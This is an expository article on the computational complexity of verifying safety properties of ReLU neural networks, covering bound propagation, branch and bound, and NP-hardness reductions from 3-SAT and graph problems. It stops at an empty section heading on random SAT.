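# Predicting which safety properties of neural networks can feasibly be verified

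## What does it mean to verify a property of a neural network?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because each test covers one input and the sets of interest usually contain infinitely many. A determined search for failures can also miss them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small network classifies an image of a handwritten eight. A standard attack, which followed the gradient of the network's error for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, found no change of up to 0.1 per pixel that altered the network's answer. An exhaustive search found such a change, which made the network label the image a two.

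Proof takes seconds for some verification problems but exceeds any reasonable time limit for others of the same size. Users mostly find out which kind they have by trying.

### Networks, properties and queries

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector, multiplies it by a matrix W of weights, adds a vector b of biases, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a ReLU network as one whose activation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero; some layers, usually the last, have no activation. Each entry of a ReLU layer is a neuron, and the number z that enters the ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function of the input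 within each one. Verification is difficult mostly because there are so many regions.

A property is a rule that every input in a stated set must lead to an output in a stated set. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of ACAS Xu, a family of 45 prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One is that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. A verification query consists of one network and one property, and the task is to prove or refute that the network satisfies the property. A single counterexample, meaning an input in the set whose output breaks the rule, is enough to refute it.

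The standard case is local robustness. For an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly and a perturbation radius ε, the input set contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no pixel changes by more than ε. The property is that the network gives all these images the correct class. Equivalently, m(x) > 0 throughout the set, where the margin m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The property holds for small ε and fails once ε passes the robustness radius of x₀, the distance from x₀ to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. As Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, a verifier can approximate this radius by binary search, using one query per step.

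Other properties on Bollig's list include fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature get the same decision) and equivalence (a small network agrees with the large one it is meant to replace). Someone has to write each property as formulas before it can be verified. Nobody can do this for "this picture shows a dog", and Bollig notes that if someone could, they would probably not need the network.

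### Soundness, completeness and timeouts

A verifier is a program that answers verification queries. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Few users would give up soundness, since a certificate from an unsound verifier gives little assurance. They are more willing to give up completeness. Many sound verifiers compute a quick, coarse estimate of the network's outputs and return "unknown" when the estimate is too coarse to settle the query.

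In the 2026 round of the field's annual contest, a verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got nothing for leaving a query unanswered, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each of the 3,618 queries had a time limit. The limits added up to 147.5 hours, an average of just under two and a half minutes per query.

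A timeout occurs when a verifier reaches its time limit without answering a query, so whether the property holds remains unknown. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one in that it resolves only a fraction of the queries, although a longer limit lets it resolve more. When computing time is limited, knowing which queries will finish matters more than the guarantee of an eventual answer.

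Many papers, including *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), use SAT to mean "counterexample found" and UNSAT to mean "property proved". SAT is also the name of a problem about Boolean formulas, described below, so "refuted" and "proved" are clearer. A separate problem is that verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, whereas computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that a guarantee for the ideal network need not hold for the deployed one.

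### A network with two neurons

Consider a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Let x range over [−1, 1], and let the property be y ≤ 1.5. The property is true because the network computes the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 on this set. A verifier has to prove the property from the weights.

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of the ways to try to verify a property. It carries a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. If the entries of a vector lie within distances r of a centre μ, then after a linear layer with weights W and biases b, Gowal and colleagues give the new centre as Wμ + b and the new distances as |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Because a ReLU never decreases, applying it to the lower and upper bounds gives the new bounds.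 The computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

In the example, the input has centre 0 and distance 1. The first layer has weights 1 and −1, so both pre-activations lie in [−1, 1]. After the ReLU, both neurons lie in [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and distance 0.5. The output y is their sum, which has centre 1 and distance 1, so y lies in [0, 2]. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic allows both neurons to output 1 at once, although in the real network one is zero whenever the other is positive.

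Interval bounds are an example of a relaxation, a simpler problem that covers every behaviour of the network and possibly others. If the rule holds in the relaxation, it also holds in the network, but if it fails in the relaxation, it may still hold in the network.

The looseness comes from unstable neurons, whose computed pre-activation range includes both positive and negative values, as [−1, 1] does for both neurons here. A neuron is stably active if its pre-activation cannot be negative on the input set, in which case its ReLU returns its input unchanged. It is stably inactive if its pre-activation cannot be positive, in which case it outputs zero. In both cases, a verifier can replace the ReLU with a linear function without losing precision.

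Tighter relaxations exist. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe one from the verifier Planet that replaces each unstable ReLU with a triangle. If the pre-activation z lies between l and u, the neuron's output h has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the third condition limits the first neuron's output to at most (x + 1)/2 and the second's to at most (1 − x)/2. These sum to 1 for every x, which proves the property in one step. The triangle is still loose, since at x = 0 it permits y = 1, while the network outputs 0. This doesn't affect the proof because the largest outputs occur at the ends of the interval, where the triangle matches the ReLU exactly. In a deeper network, loose bounds on one layer loosen the bounds on the next, so the bounds get looser with depth.

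### Branch and bound

When a relaxation is too loose, a verifier can split the problem in two and try again on each part, where the ranges are narrower. This method is called branch and bound. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verification methods were special cases of it. The procedure keeps a list of open regions, which at first contains only the whole input set.

1. Take a region off the list and bound the output on it with a relaxation.
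2. If the bound satisfies the property, the region needs no more work.
3. If not, try some inputs from the region. If one of them breaks the rule, stop: the property is false.
4. If none does, split the region in two and put both parts on the list.
5. If the list is empty, stop: the property is true. Otherwise go back to step 1.

With plain interval bounds, the two-neuron network takes three rounds.

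| Region | Range of x | Range of −x | Bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | y ≤ 2 | Split at x = 0 |
| Right half | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | y ≤ 1 | Proved |
| Left half | [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | y ≤ 1 | Proved |

The split works because it makes both neurons stable. On the right half, the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, so the network computes y = x. On the left half, it computes y = −x.

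A verifier can also split on a neuron, assuming a pre-activation of at least zero in one branch and below zero in the other. Once it has fixed every unstable neuron this way, the network is linear on the remaining inputs, and linear programming (the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints) settles the case exactly. Branch and bound can therefore be complete even though the relaxation inside it is not. Each neuron has two phases, so k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. The two-neuron network has four, but the case with both neurons active contains only x = 0, and the case with both inactive contains no inputs.

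A verifier's bounds determine whether it avoids such empty cases. If the first neuron is active, then x ≥ 0, so the second neuron is inactive. But a method that bounds each neuron separately does not apply the assumption x ≥ 0 to the second neuron. It still allows that neuron an output of 1, so the bound stays at y ≤ 2 despite the split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this weakness of plain bound propagation and how β-CROWN remedies it by using the assumptions from each split to compute the bounds.

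Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons. If all of them were unstable, there would be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to enumerate. Verification is possible because a good enough bound at one node of the search tree makes it unnecessary to check any of the cases beneath that node.

### The main families of verifier

Verifiers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine a search over true-or-false choices, here the phases of neurons, with a procedure for linear arithmetic. Reluplex, an early example, delays splitting a neuron as long as possible. Mixed-integer programming verifiers, such as the one by Tjeng and colleagues, give each unstable neuron a variable that must equal 0 or 1 and pass the resulting constraints to a general optimiser. Bound-propagation verifiers pass linear bounds that are quick to compute through the network, often on graphics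 processors, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose to settle the property.

According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), tools from the last family, bound propagation, have won every recent VNN-COMP, and the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, is one of them. Some tools use methods from more than one family. α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, and the runner-up, vibecheck, combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver.

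### SAT, NP and coNP

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the running time grows with the input size n. They count a problem as tractable if the time grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. If the time grows like 2ⁿ, adding one to n doubles the work, so faster hardware helps very little.

The reference point for hard problems is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. In the usual form the formula is a series of clauses joined by "and". Each clause is a series of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. When every clause has three literals the problem is 3-SAT. Bollig gives this example:

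(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

Setting X₂ and X₃ to true satisfies all three clauses, whatever the other two variables are. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, but checking any one of them takes a single pass through the formula.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. In coNP, every no answer has such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of NP, but nobody has found one. A problem is NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP, as SAT and 3-SAT are.

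Deciding whether a property has a counterexample is in NP, because we can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. Deciding whether the property holds on the whole input set is the complementary problem, so it is in coNP. For ReLU networks, the first problem is NP-complete and the second is coNP-complete. This fits the experience of using a verifier, where one lucky guess can refute a false property but no comparable shortcut is known for proving a true one. The proof that branch and bound produces is the search tree itself, which may have as many as 2ᵏ leaves.

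### Worst case and typical cost

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If, as most researchers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, then every complete verifier is slow on some queries, and increasingly so as networks grow. NP-hardness does not determine which queries these are or whether anyone has a reason to pose them. A network of any size is easy to verify on an input set where all its neurons are stable, because it is a single linear function there. Researchers therefore have to measure how long verifiers typically take on the queries people do pose.

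Tjeng and colleagues took such measurements on a classifier of handwritten digits, trained for robustness, with ε = 0.1. Their solver explored 1.91 nodes of the search tree per image on average, and the median was zero, so it never had to branch for at least half of the images. Queries took 3.5 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent computing bounds, and none timed out. The researchers then changed only how the verifier computed the neurons' ranges, allowing the input to be any image instead of only those within ε of the original. With the same network and properties, the average rose to about 650 nodes and 58 seconds, and roughly one query in 200 timed out.

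The time needed to answer a query depends on the verifier as well as on the query. On 188 properties of ACAS Xu, Bunel and colleagues found that Reluplex solved 79% with a limit of two hours each, while their own best version of branch and bound solved 98% within one hour. But when they varied the size of a small network and the property to prove, the running times of the different methods followed similar trends. They took this as a sign that hard properties are hard in themselves, which would make it worthwhile to look for causes of long running times in the query. This evidence is thin, since it comes from 27 queries on networks with at most a few hundred neurons. *E-Globe* (2026) gives another reason to expect some regularity in running times. It attributes part of its speed to structure that training leaves in a network, such as sparsity and a few dominant patterns of active neurons.

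Katz and colleagues compared neural network verification to SAT solving when they introduced Reluplex. They expected it to perform poorly in the worst case but often reasonably in practice, as SAT solvers do. SAT researchers have learned to estimate a solver's running time before it starts, using measurements of the formula that are quick to compute. If the same is possible for neural networks, a safety team could estimate how long a query would take before running it, and choose which guarantees to pursue accordingly.

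## What do the hardness theorems rule out?

A hardness theorem for verification proves that, if some unproved assumption is true, no algorithm can answer every query of a certain kind within a certain time. The weakest assumption in use is P ≠ NP, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems. It is widely believed, but nobody had proved it by December 2026. The first hardness theorem for neural networks was about ReLU networks in general, so shallow networks, narrow networks or networks with few inputs might still have been easy to verify. Later theorems, some as recent as 2026, showed that most of these restricted cases are hard too.

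### The first proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues published an NP-completeness proof together with Reluplex in 2017. Such a proof must show that the problem is in NP and, by translating a known hard problem into it, that it is NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in both parts of the proof but saw no reason to doubt the result.

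For the first part, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the short proof of a yes answer. This works only if the counterexample is short enough to write down. Inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and the 2017 proof did not show that a counterexample of manageable length always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of each ReLU neuron's phase (active or inactive), which needs only one bit per neuron. Once the phases are fixed, linear programming settles the query in polynomial time, so the difficulty of verification lies in choosing the phases.

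The gap in the second part came from translating true-or-false variables into real-valued inputs. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork to each input that was supposed to accept only values within a tiny distance ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes

z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired this part, slightly differently, in a later version of their paper.

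Sälzer and Lange then looked for the simplest networks that are still hard to verify, and found that one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness. In deeper networks, the problem stays NP-hard even if each ReLU neuron has only one input with a non-zero weight. It also stays NP-hard if every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number, for any choice of those two numbers.

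### Translating a formula into a network

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a translation from 3-SAT that is simple enough to work through in full. Each Boolean variable Xᵢ becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value ℓ = xᵢ if it is Xᵢ and ℓ = 1 − xᵢ if it is "not Xᵢ". A clause whose literals have values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, with average L, becomes four ReLU neurons:

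hⱼ = ReLU(ℓⱼ − ½) for j = 1, 2, 3, and r = ReLU(L − ⅓).

The clause contributes

c = ⅔(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) − r

to the output, and the output of the network is the sum of the contributions of all m clauses. The network has one hidden layer with 4m neurons, and a program can write it down about as fast as it can read the formula.

For the clause (X₁ or X₂ or X₃), four inputs give these values:

| (x₁, x₂, x₃) | h₁ + h₂ + h₃ | L | r | c |
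|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | ½ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | ½ | ⅙ | −⅙ |

The first three neurons together add ⅓ for each true literal, and the fourth subtracts everything beyond the first ⅓. A true clause therefore contributes ⅓ however many of its literals are true, and a false clause contributes nothing. The last row shows that an input halfway between true and false scores worse than a false clause.

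To turn this into a proof, we need to know that no fractional input can beat the best assignment of zeros and ones. Let δⱼ be the distance from ℓⱼ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Then

⅔hⱼ = (ℓⱼ − δⱼ)/3.

If ℓⱼ is at most ½, then δⱼ = ℓⱼ and both sides are zero. If ℓⱼ is larger, then δⱼ = 1 − ℓⱼ and both sides equal (2ℓⱼ − 1)/3. Adding the three equations gives L − D/3, where D = δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃. Subtracting r from L leaves the smaller of L and ⅓, so

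c = min(L, ⅓) − D/3.

Rounding every input to 0 or 1, with ½ rounded up to 1, does not lower c. If the rounded assignment makes the clause true, c is ⅓ after rounding. It was at most ⅓ before, because the minimum is at most ⅓ and D is never negative. If the rounded assignment makes the clause false, c is 0 after rounding. Before rounding, every ℓⱼ was at most ½, so D/3 = L and c = min(L, ⅓) − L, which is at most 0.

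The network therefore reaches its maximum at an input made of zeros and ones. At such an input the output is (m − u)/3, where u is the number of false clauses. If u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false, the maximum over all inputs is

(m − u*)/3.

A satisfiable formula has u* = 0, so the network's maximum output is m/3, while for an unsatisfiable formula it is at most (m − 1)/3. The property "the output never exceeds (m − 1)/3" therefore holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and a verifier that could decide every such property in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Soltanalian also built the networks for 18 small random formulas, with 72 to 188 neurons each, and an exact optimiser found the predicted maximum for each one, up to rounding error.

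Bollig's three-clause formula from the previous section becomes a network with 12 neurons and the property y ≤ ⅔. Setting x₂ and x₃ to 1 gives y = 1, so the property is false. The eight clauses that contain X₁, X₂ and X₃, one for each combination of negations, give a true property. Any assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the maximum of y is 7/3.

The relaxations that verifiers use also fail on these networks. All 4m neurons are unstable on the input set. The triangle relaxation allows each hⱼ to be as large as ℓⱼ/2, which allows c to be as large as min(L, ⅓). At the centre of the input set, where every input is ½, this limit is ⅓ for every clause, so the relaxation gives the bound m/3 for every formula, satisfiable or not. The true output there is −m/6. A verifier therefore has to start splitting before its bounds give any information about the formula.

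### Shallow networks and small input sets

Soltanalian's networks have one hidden layer, so restricting depth alone does not make verification easy. But their input set is everything between all-zeros and all-ones, whereas a robustness query covers only a small neighbourhood of one input. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verification remains hard in the worst case even on a small neighbourhood. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, it is coNP-hard for any fixed input set that contains a ball of any size, and for any threshold on the output.

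Their proof starts from a graph whose edges have weights wᵢⱼ, some positive and some negative. The question is whether the vertices can form two groups such that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex and computes

y = Σ wᵢⱼ (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)) = Σ wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the edges. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, y is the total weight between the groups. Froese, Grillo and Skutella showed that y is positive somewhere only if some grouping has a positive total. Because the network has no biases, halving the input halves the output. A positive output anywhere therefore implies positive outputs arbitrarily close to the origin, and suitable biases move the origin to the middle of whichever input set the query uses.

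The construction depends on every neuron switching between active and inactive at the centre of the input set, so none of them becomes stable, however small the perturbation radius. The neurons of a trained network are unlikely to all switch at a given image, so the theorem is a weak guide to robustness queries with very small ε.

### Few inputs and few layers

Some networks that matter for safety have few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, which have five. Researchers also often assume that images and other high-dimensional data lie near a surface of much lower dimension. It would therefore be useful if verification were always fast for networks with few inputs.

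Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe the obvious algorithm, which lists all the linear regions of the network. Let d be the number of inputs, n the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer, and ℓ the number of layers including the output layer, so that ℓ − 1 layers are hidden. Each neuron in the first hidden layer changes phase along a flat boundary (a hyperplane), and n such boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most about nᵈ regions. Within each region the pre-activations of the next layer are linear, so that layer divides the region into at most about nᵈ pieces again. After all hidden layers there are up to about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. One small set of linear programs per region settles the query, and the total time is

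n^((ℓ−1)d) × a polynomial in the size of the query.

For fixed d and ℓ this is a polynomial, but its exponent is large. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases, but still too many to enumerate.

A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a polynomial in the input size, for some function f. For example, with d = 10 and n = 1,000, an algorithm with running time 2ᵈn² takes about a billion steps, while one with running time nᵈ takes 10³⁰.

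Froese, Grillo and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, deciding whether a network has a positive output anywhere is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. For a network with ℓ layers, the problem is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in that parameter for every ℓ ≥ 2. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on each contain the one before, and complexity theorists believe that the hardest problems in each are not fixed-parameter tractable. A network with one hidden layer (ℓ = 2) already gives W[1]-hardness, and each further layer raises this lower bound by one class.

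Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved this for one hidden layer by translating a problem about graphs. The usual translations from SAT cannot prove it, because they use one input per variable. In the graph problem, each node has one of k colours, and the question is whether there are k nodes, one of each colour, with an edge between every two. The network has k inputs, one per colour, and an input selects a node when its value is close to that node's number. Three ReLU neurons per node produce a spike that rises from 0 to 1 at the node's number and falls back to 0. Three more per edge produce a spike where the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the edge's two node numbers.

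The node numbers are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, so the sum identifies the edge. When the inputs select k nodes with all the required edges, every colour and every pair of colours contributes 1, and the output is k + k(k − 1)/2. If no such nodes exist, the output is at least 1 lower for every input. For three colours, the maximum is 6 if such nodes exist and at most 5 otherwise. The graph can have thousands of nodes while the network has only k inputs, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would give one for the graph problem, which is W[1]-hard.

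The Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a sharper result. It is the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)), so the exponent has to grow at least in proportion to n. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP in that it implies P ≠ NP, but the converse is not known. If it holds, the exponent of the running time has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. Listing the regions is therefore essentially optimal, though an algorithm whose exponent was a tenth as large would not contradict the theorem and would be a great improvement.

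Verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. The proof encodes a list of variables as the digits of one number, and each successive layer extracts one digit. It is also NP-hard to approximate a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor. Incomplete verifiers can be fast, but if P ≠ NP, a fast one cannot come with a general guarantee that its bounds are within some factor of the true value.

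### Narrow layers

The width of a network is the number of neurons in each hidden layer. The translation from 3-SAT above uses 4m neurons side by side, so deep networks with very narrow layers might be easier to verify. Networks of width 1 are easier because each layer passes on a single number. The whole network then computes a function that only rises or only falls, with few enough linear pieces for a polynomial-time algorithm.

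*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen et al., October 2026) proves that verification is already NP-complete at width 4 for networks with a single input that can take any value in [0, 1]. At width 3, the paper proves this only when the input must come from a special discrete set. Whether verification is NP-complete remains open at widths 2 and 3 for inputs from the whole interval, and at width 2 for inputs from the discrete set.

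The proof encodes an entire assignment as one number, whose base-4 digits are 1 for a true variable and 3 for a false one. For example, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. These digits leave a gap between the numbers that start with 1 and those that start with 3, and the network can change its output gradually inside that gap. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and a ReLU network cannot compute a jump.

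The property has to cover every number in [0, 1], including those that do not encode an assignment. To detect these, Bournez and colleagues use a function F that equals 4x − 1 for x from ¼ up to ½, 4x − 3 for x from ¾ up to 1, and 1 everywhere else. If the first base-4 digit is 1 or 3, F removes it. Otherwise F gives 1, and further applications leave it at 1. For example, F takes 7/16 to ¾ and then to 0, but takes 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 1. After n applications, the result is zero only for the 2ⁿ numbers that encode an assignment of n variables. A layer of width 2 can be reused n times to do this, so the width does not depend on the number of variables.

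F itself has jumps, so the network uses a continuous version with very steep ramps of width ε. For a formula with m clauses and n variables, the proof sets

ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2).

With 20 clauses and 8 variables, ε is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁷. The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so an ordinary computer could not run this network as written. The theorem is correct for the idealised, unrounded networks that verifiers analyse, but it is poor evidence that a narrow network of the kind people deploy would be hard to verify.

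In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) reached NP-completeness at width 4 by a different route in November. They built networks that simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, when repeatedly applied to their own output. This is relevant to controllers, which act over many time steps. Deciding whether such a network can reach a forbidden state within T steps is NP-complete when T is written as a string of T marks. When T is written in binary, the problem is complete for NEXP, a class that provably contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every query. The last two results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming P ≠ NP.

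Other changes to the network can also make verification harder. Exact verification with smooth activation functions such as tanh involves equations that nobody knows how to decide in general, although the problem is in NP if the verifier may ignore differences below a fixed tolerance. Quantised networks, which compute with low-precision integers, can be harder to verify than ReLU networks with ideal arithmetic, because verifying their exact bit-level behaviour is PSPACE-hard and the class PSPACE contains all of NP.

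### Random noise on the weights

Many of these constructions look fragile because they depend on exact weights. Perhaps the hard networks are isolated, and a slight random change to the weights would make any of them easy to verify. Smoothed analysis makes this idea precise. An adversary chooses the worst instance, random noise slightly changes each of its numbers, and difficulty is the average running time over the noise. This method explained why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice despite being slow in the worst case.

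Soltanalian showed that no such explanation works for verification in general. In this model, every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and is then clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded to a fine grid. The theorem holds at σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, for networks with one hidden layer whose original weights lie between −1 and 1. If a sound and complete verifier had a polynomial average running time for every original network, then randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small probability of error, which means NP would be contained in BPP. Researchers believe that NP is not contained in BPP, but this too is unproved and is at least as strong an assumption as P ≠ NP.

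The translation from 3-SAT given above is not enough to prove this theorem. If the best assignment leaves only one clause false, the maximum is ⅓ lower than for a satisfiable formula, however large the network is. The combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights and eventually exceeds that difference. Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false.

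The network's maximum is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 3m/10 for the others. A threshold halfway between these values is m/60 (about 0.0167m) from each. At the chosen noise level, the average shift in the output is at most about 0.009m. This bound and the distance to the threshold both grow in proportion to m, so the average shift stays smaller than that distance as the network grows. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

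Soltanalian illustrated the difference numerically with networks made of up to 128 identical blocks. When every block contained a false clause, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time stayed near 0.0011 as blocks were added. When only one block contained a false clause, that noise level fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085.

The theorem does not change the input set, which is again the whole range from all-zeros to all-ones. It does not combine with the result on small input sets by Froese, Grillo and Skutella, because their networks need all neurons to switch at one point and noise on the biases would move the switching points apart. Whether robustness queries with a small radius remain hard after noise is a separate question, and closer to what users of verifiers face.

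### Queries with fast algorithms

Linear programming can settle any query about a network without ReLU neurons in polynomial time. A network with k ReLU neurons requires solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs. Sälzer and Lange concluded that verification takes polynomial time whenever the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. Only unstable neurons count towards k, so a network with a million neurons, 20 of them unstable, needs at most about a million linear programs, and usually far fewer. This is the most useful tractable case because the number of unstable neurons depends on the query and the training as well as the size of the network.

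Soltanalian names monotonicity as another property that could allow polynomial-time algorithms. The simplest example is a network whose weights are all non-negative. Raising an input never lowers the output of such a network, so the largest output on a box-shaped input set occurs where every input is at its upper limit. Running the network once at that point gives the maximum.

Some properties other than the usual input-output ones are also easier to decide. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, which matters for networks meant to be run in reverse. For a single layer of ReLU neurons with d inputs, Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable in d. Their algorithm's running time is (d + 1)ᵈ multiplied by a polynomial.

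The algorithm for deciding whether a single layer is injective searches for a region of the input space in which the active neurons carry too little information to recover the input. At each step it picks a neuron to make active, and by a theorem of geometry it needs to consider at most d + 1 candidates, where d is the number of inputs. Each choice adds one independent piece of information, so each branch ends after at most d choices. With three inputs, the search tree has at most about 64 branches, however many neurons the layer has. This advantage disappears in deeper networks. Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved in 2026 that deciding injectivity is not fixed-parameter tractable for networks with two or more hidden layers, unless W[1] collapses.

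The same paper lists two questions that are easy for one hidden layer and hard for two: whether the network outputs zero for every input, and whether it computes a convex function, one whose graph never bends downwards. With one hidden layer, the function can bend only along the flat boundaries where neurons change phase. Convexity can therefore be tested by grouping the neurons that share a boundary and checking that no group bends the function downwards. A second hidden layer produces bent boundaries, so this check no longer works.

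Input-convex networks are convex by construction, because all weights after the first layer are non-negative. A linear program can therefore find the smallest output of such a network, which makes it easy to prove that the output stays above a threshold. Proving that it stays below one is still hard. For example, the network Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, summed over the edges of a graph, is input-convex. Soltanalian points out that its maximum over inputs in [0, 1] is the largest possible number of edges between the two groups when the vertices are split in two, which is NP-hard to compute.

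Froese, Grillo and colleagues also studied the Lipschitz constant of input-convex networks, which is the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. For a network with d inputs, 2d linear programs are enough to compute it if the change in the input is measured as the sum of the changes to all inputs. If it is measured as the largest change to any single input, as in the standard robustness query, their method needs 2ᵈ linear programs. This is feasible for a controller with five inputs, which needs 32, but not for an image with 784 pixels.

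### Worst-case networks and trained networks

None of these theorems shows that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and Soltanalian says so explicitly. Every proof uses networks built from a formula, a graph or a Turing machine, and nobody has shown that training on images or flight data produces anything similar. Training sometimes produces networks on which many queries are easy. For the robustly trained digit classifier of Tjeng and colleagues, at least half of the queries needed no branching.

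Sälzer and Lange concluded from their results that anyone was unlikely to find a class of networks that is both useful in practice and verifiable in polynomial time. Later work has mostly supported this for classes defined by architecture, where limits on depth, width or the number of inputs don't make verification easy unless they are extreme or combined. A limit on the number of unstable neurons is different, because that number can vary greatly between networks with the same architecture, and between queries about the same network.

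Hardness theorems also describe only how running time grows across an infinite family of queries. For any single network and property, either a program that just prints "true" or one that just prints "false" gives the right answer almost instantly. A safety team therefore can't use the theorems to predict whether a particular query will take a minute or a year.

Each of Soltanalian's networks encodes a formula, and deciding whether the safety property holds means deciding whether that formula is satisfiable. A modern solver can handle some formulas in a fraction of a second but can't solve others of the same size in any practical amount of time. Researchers learned a good deal about which formulas are hard by generating them at random.

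## When are satisfiability problems hard?

A random 3-SAT formula has n variables and m clauses. Each clause contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability ½. The ratio α = m/n is the clause density. Random k-SAT is the same model with k variables per clause. The model suits experiments because a researcher can fix n and measure how a solver's running time changes as α increases.

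### The easy-hard-easy pattern

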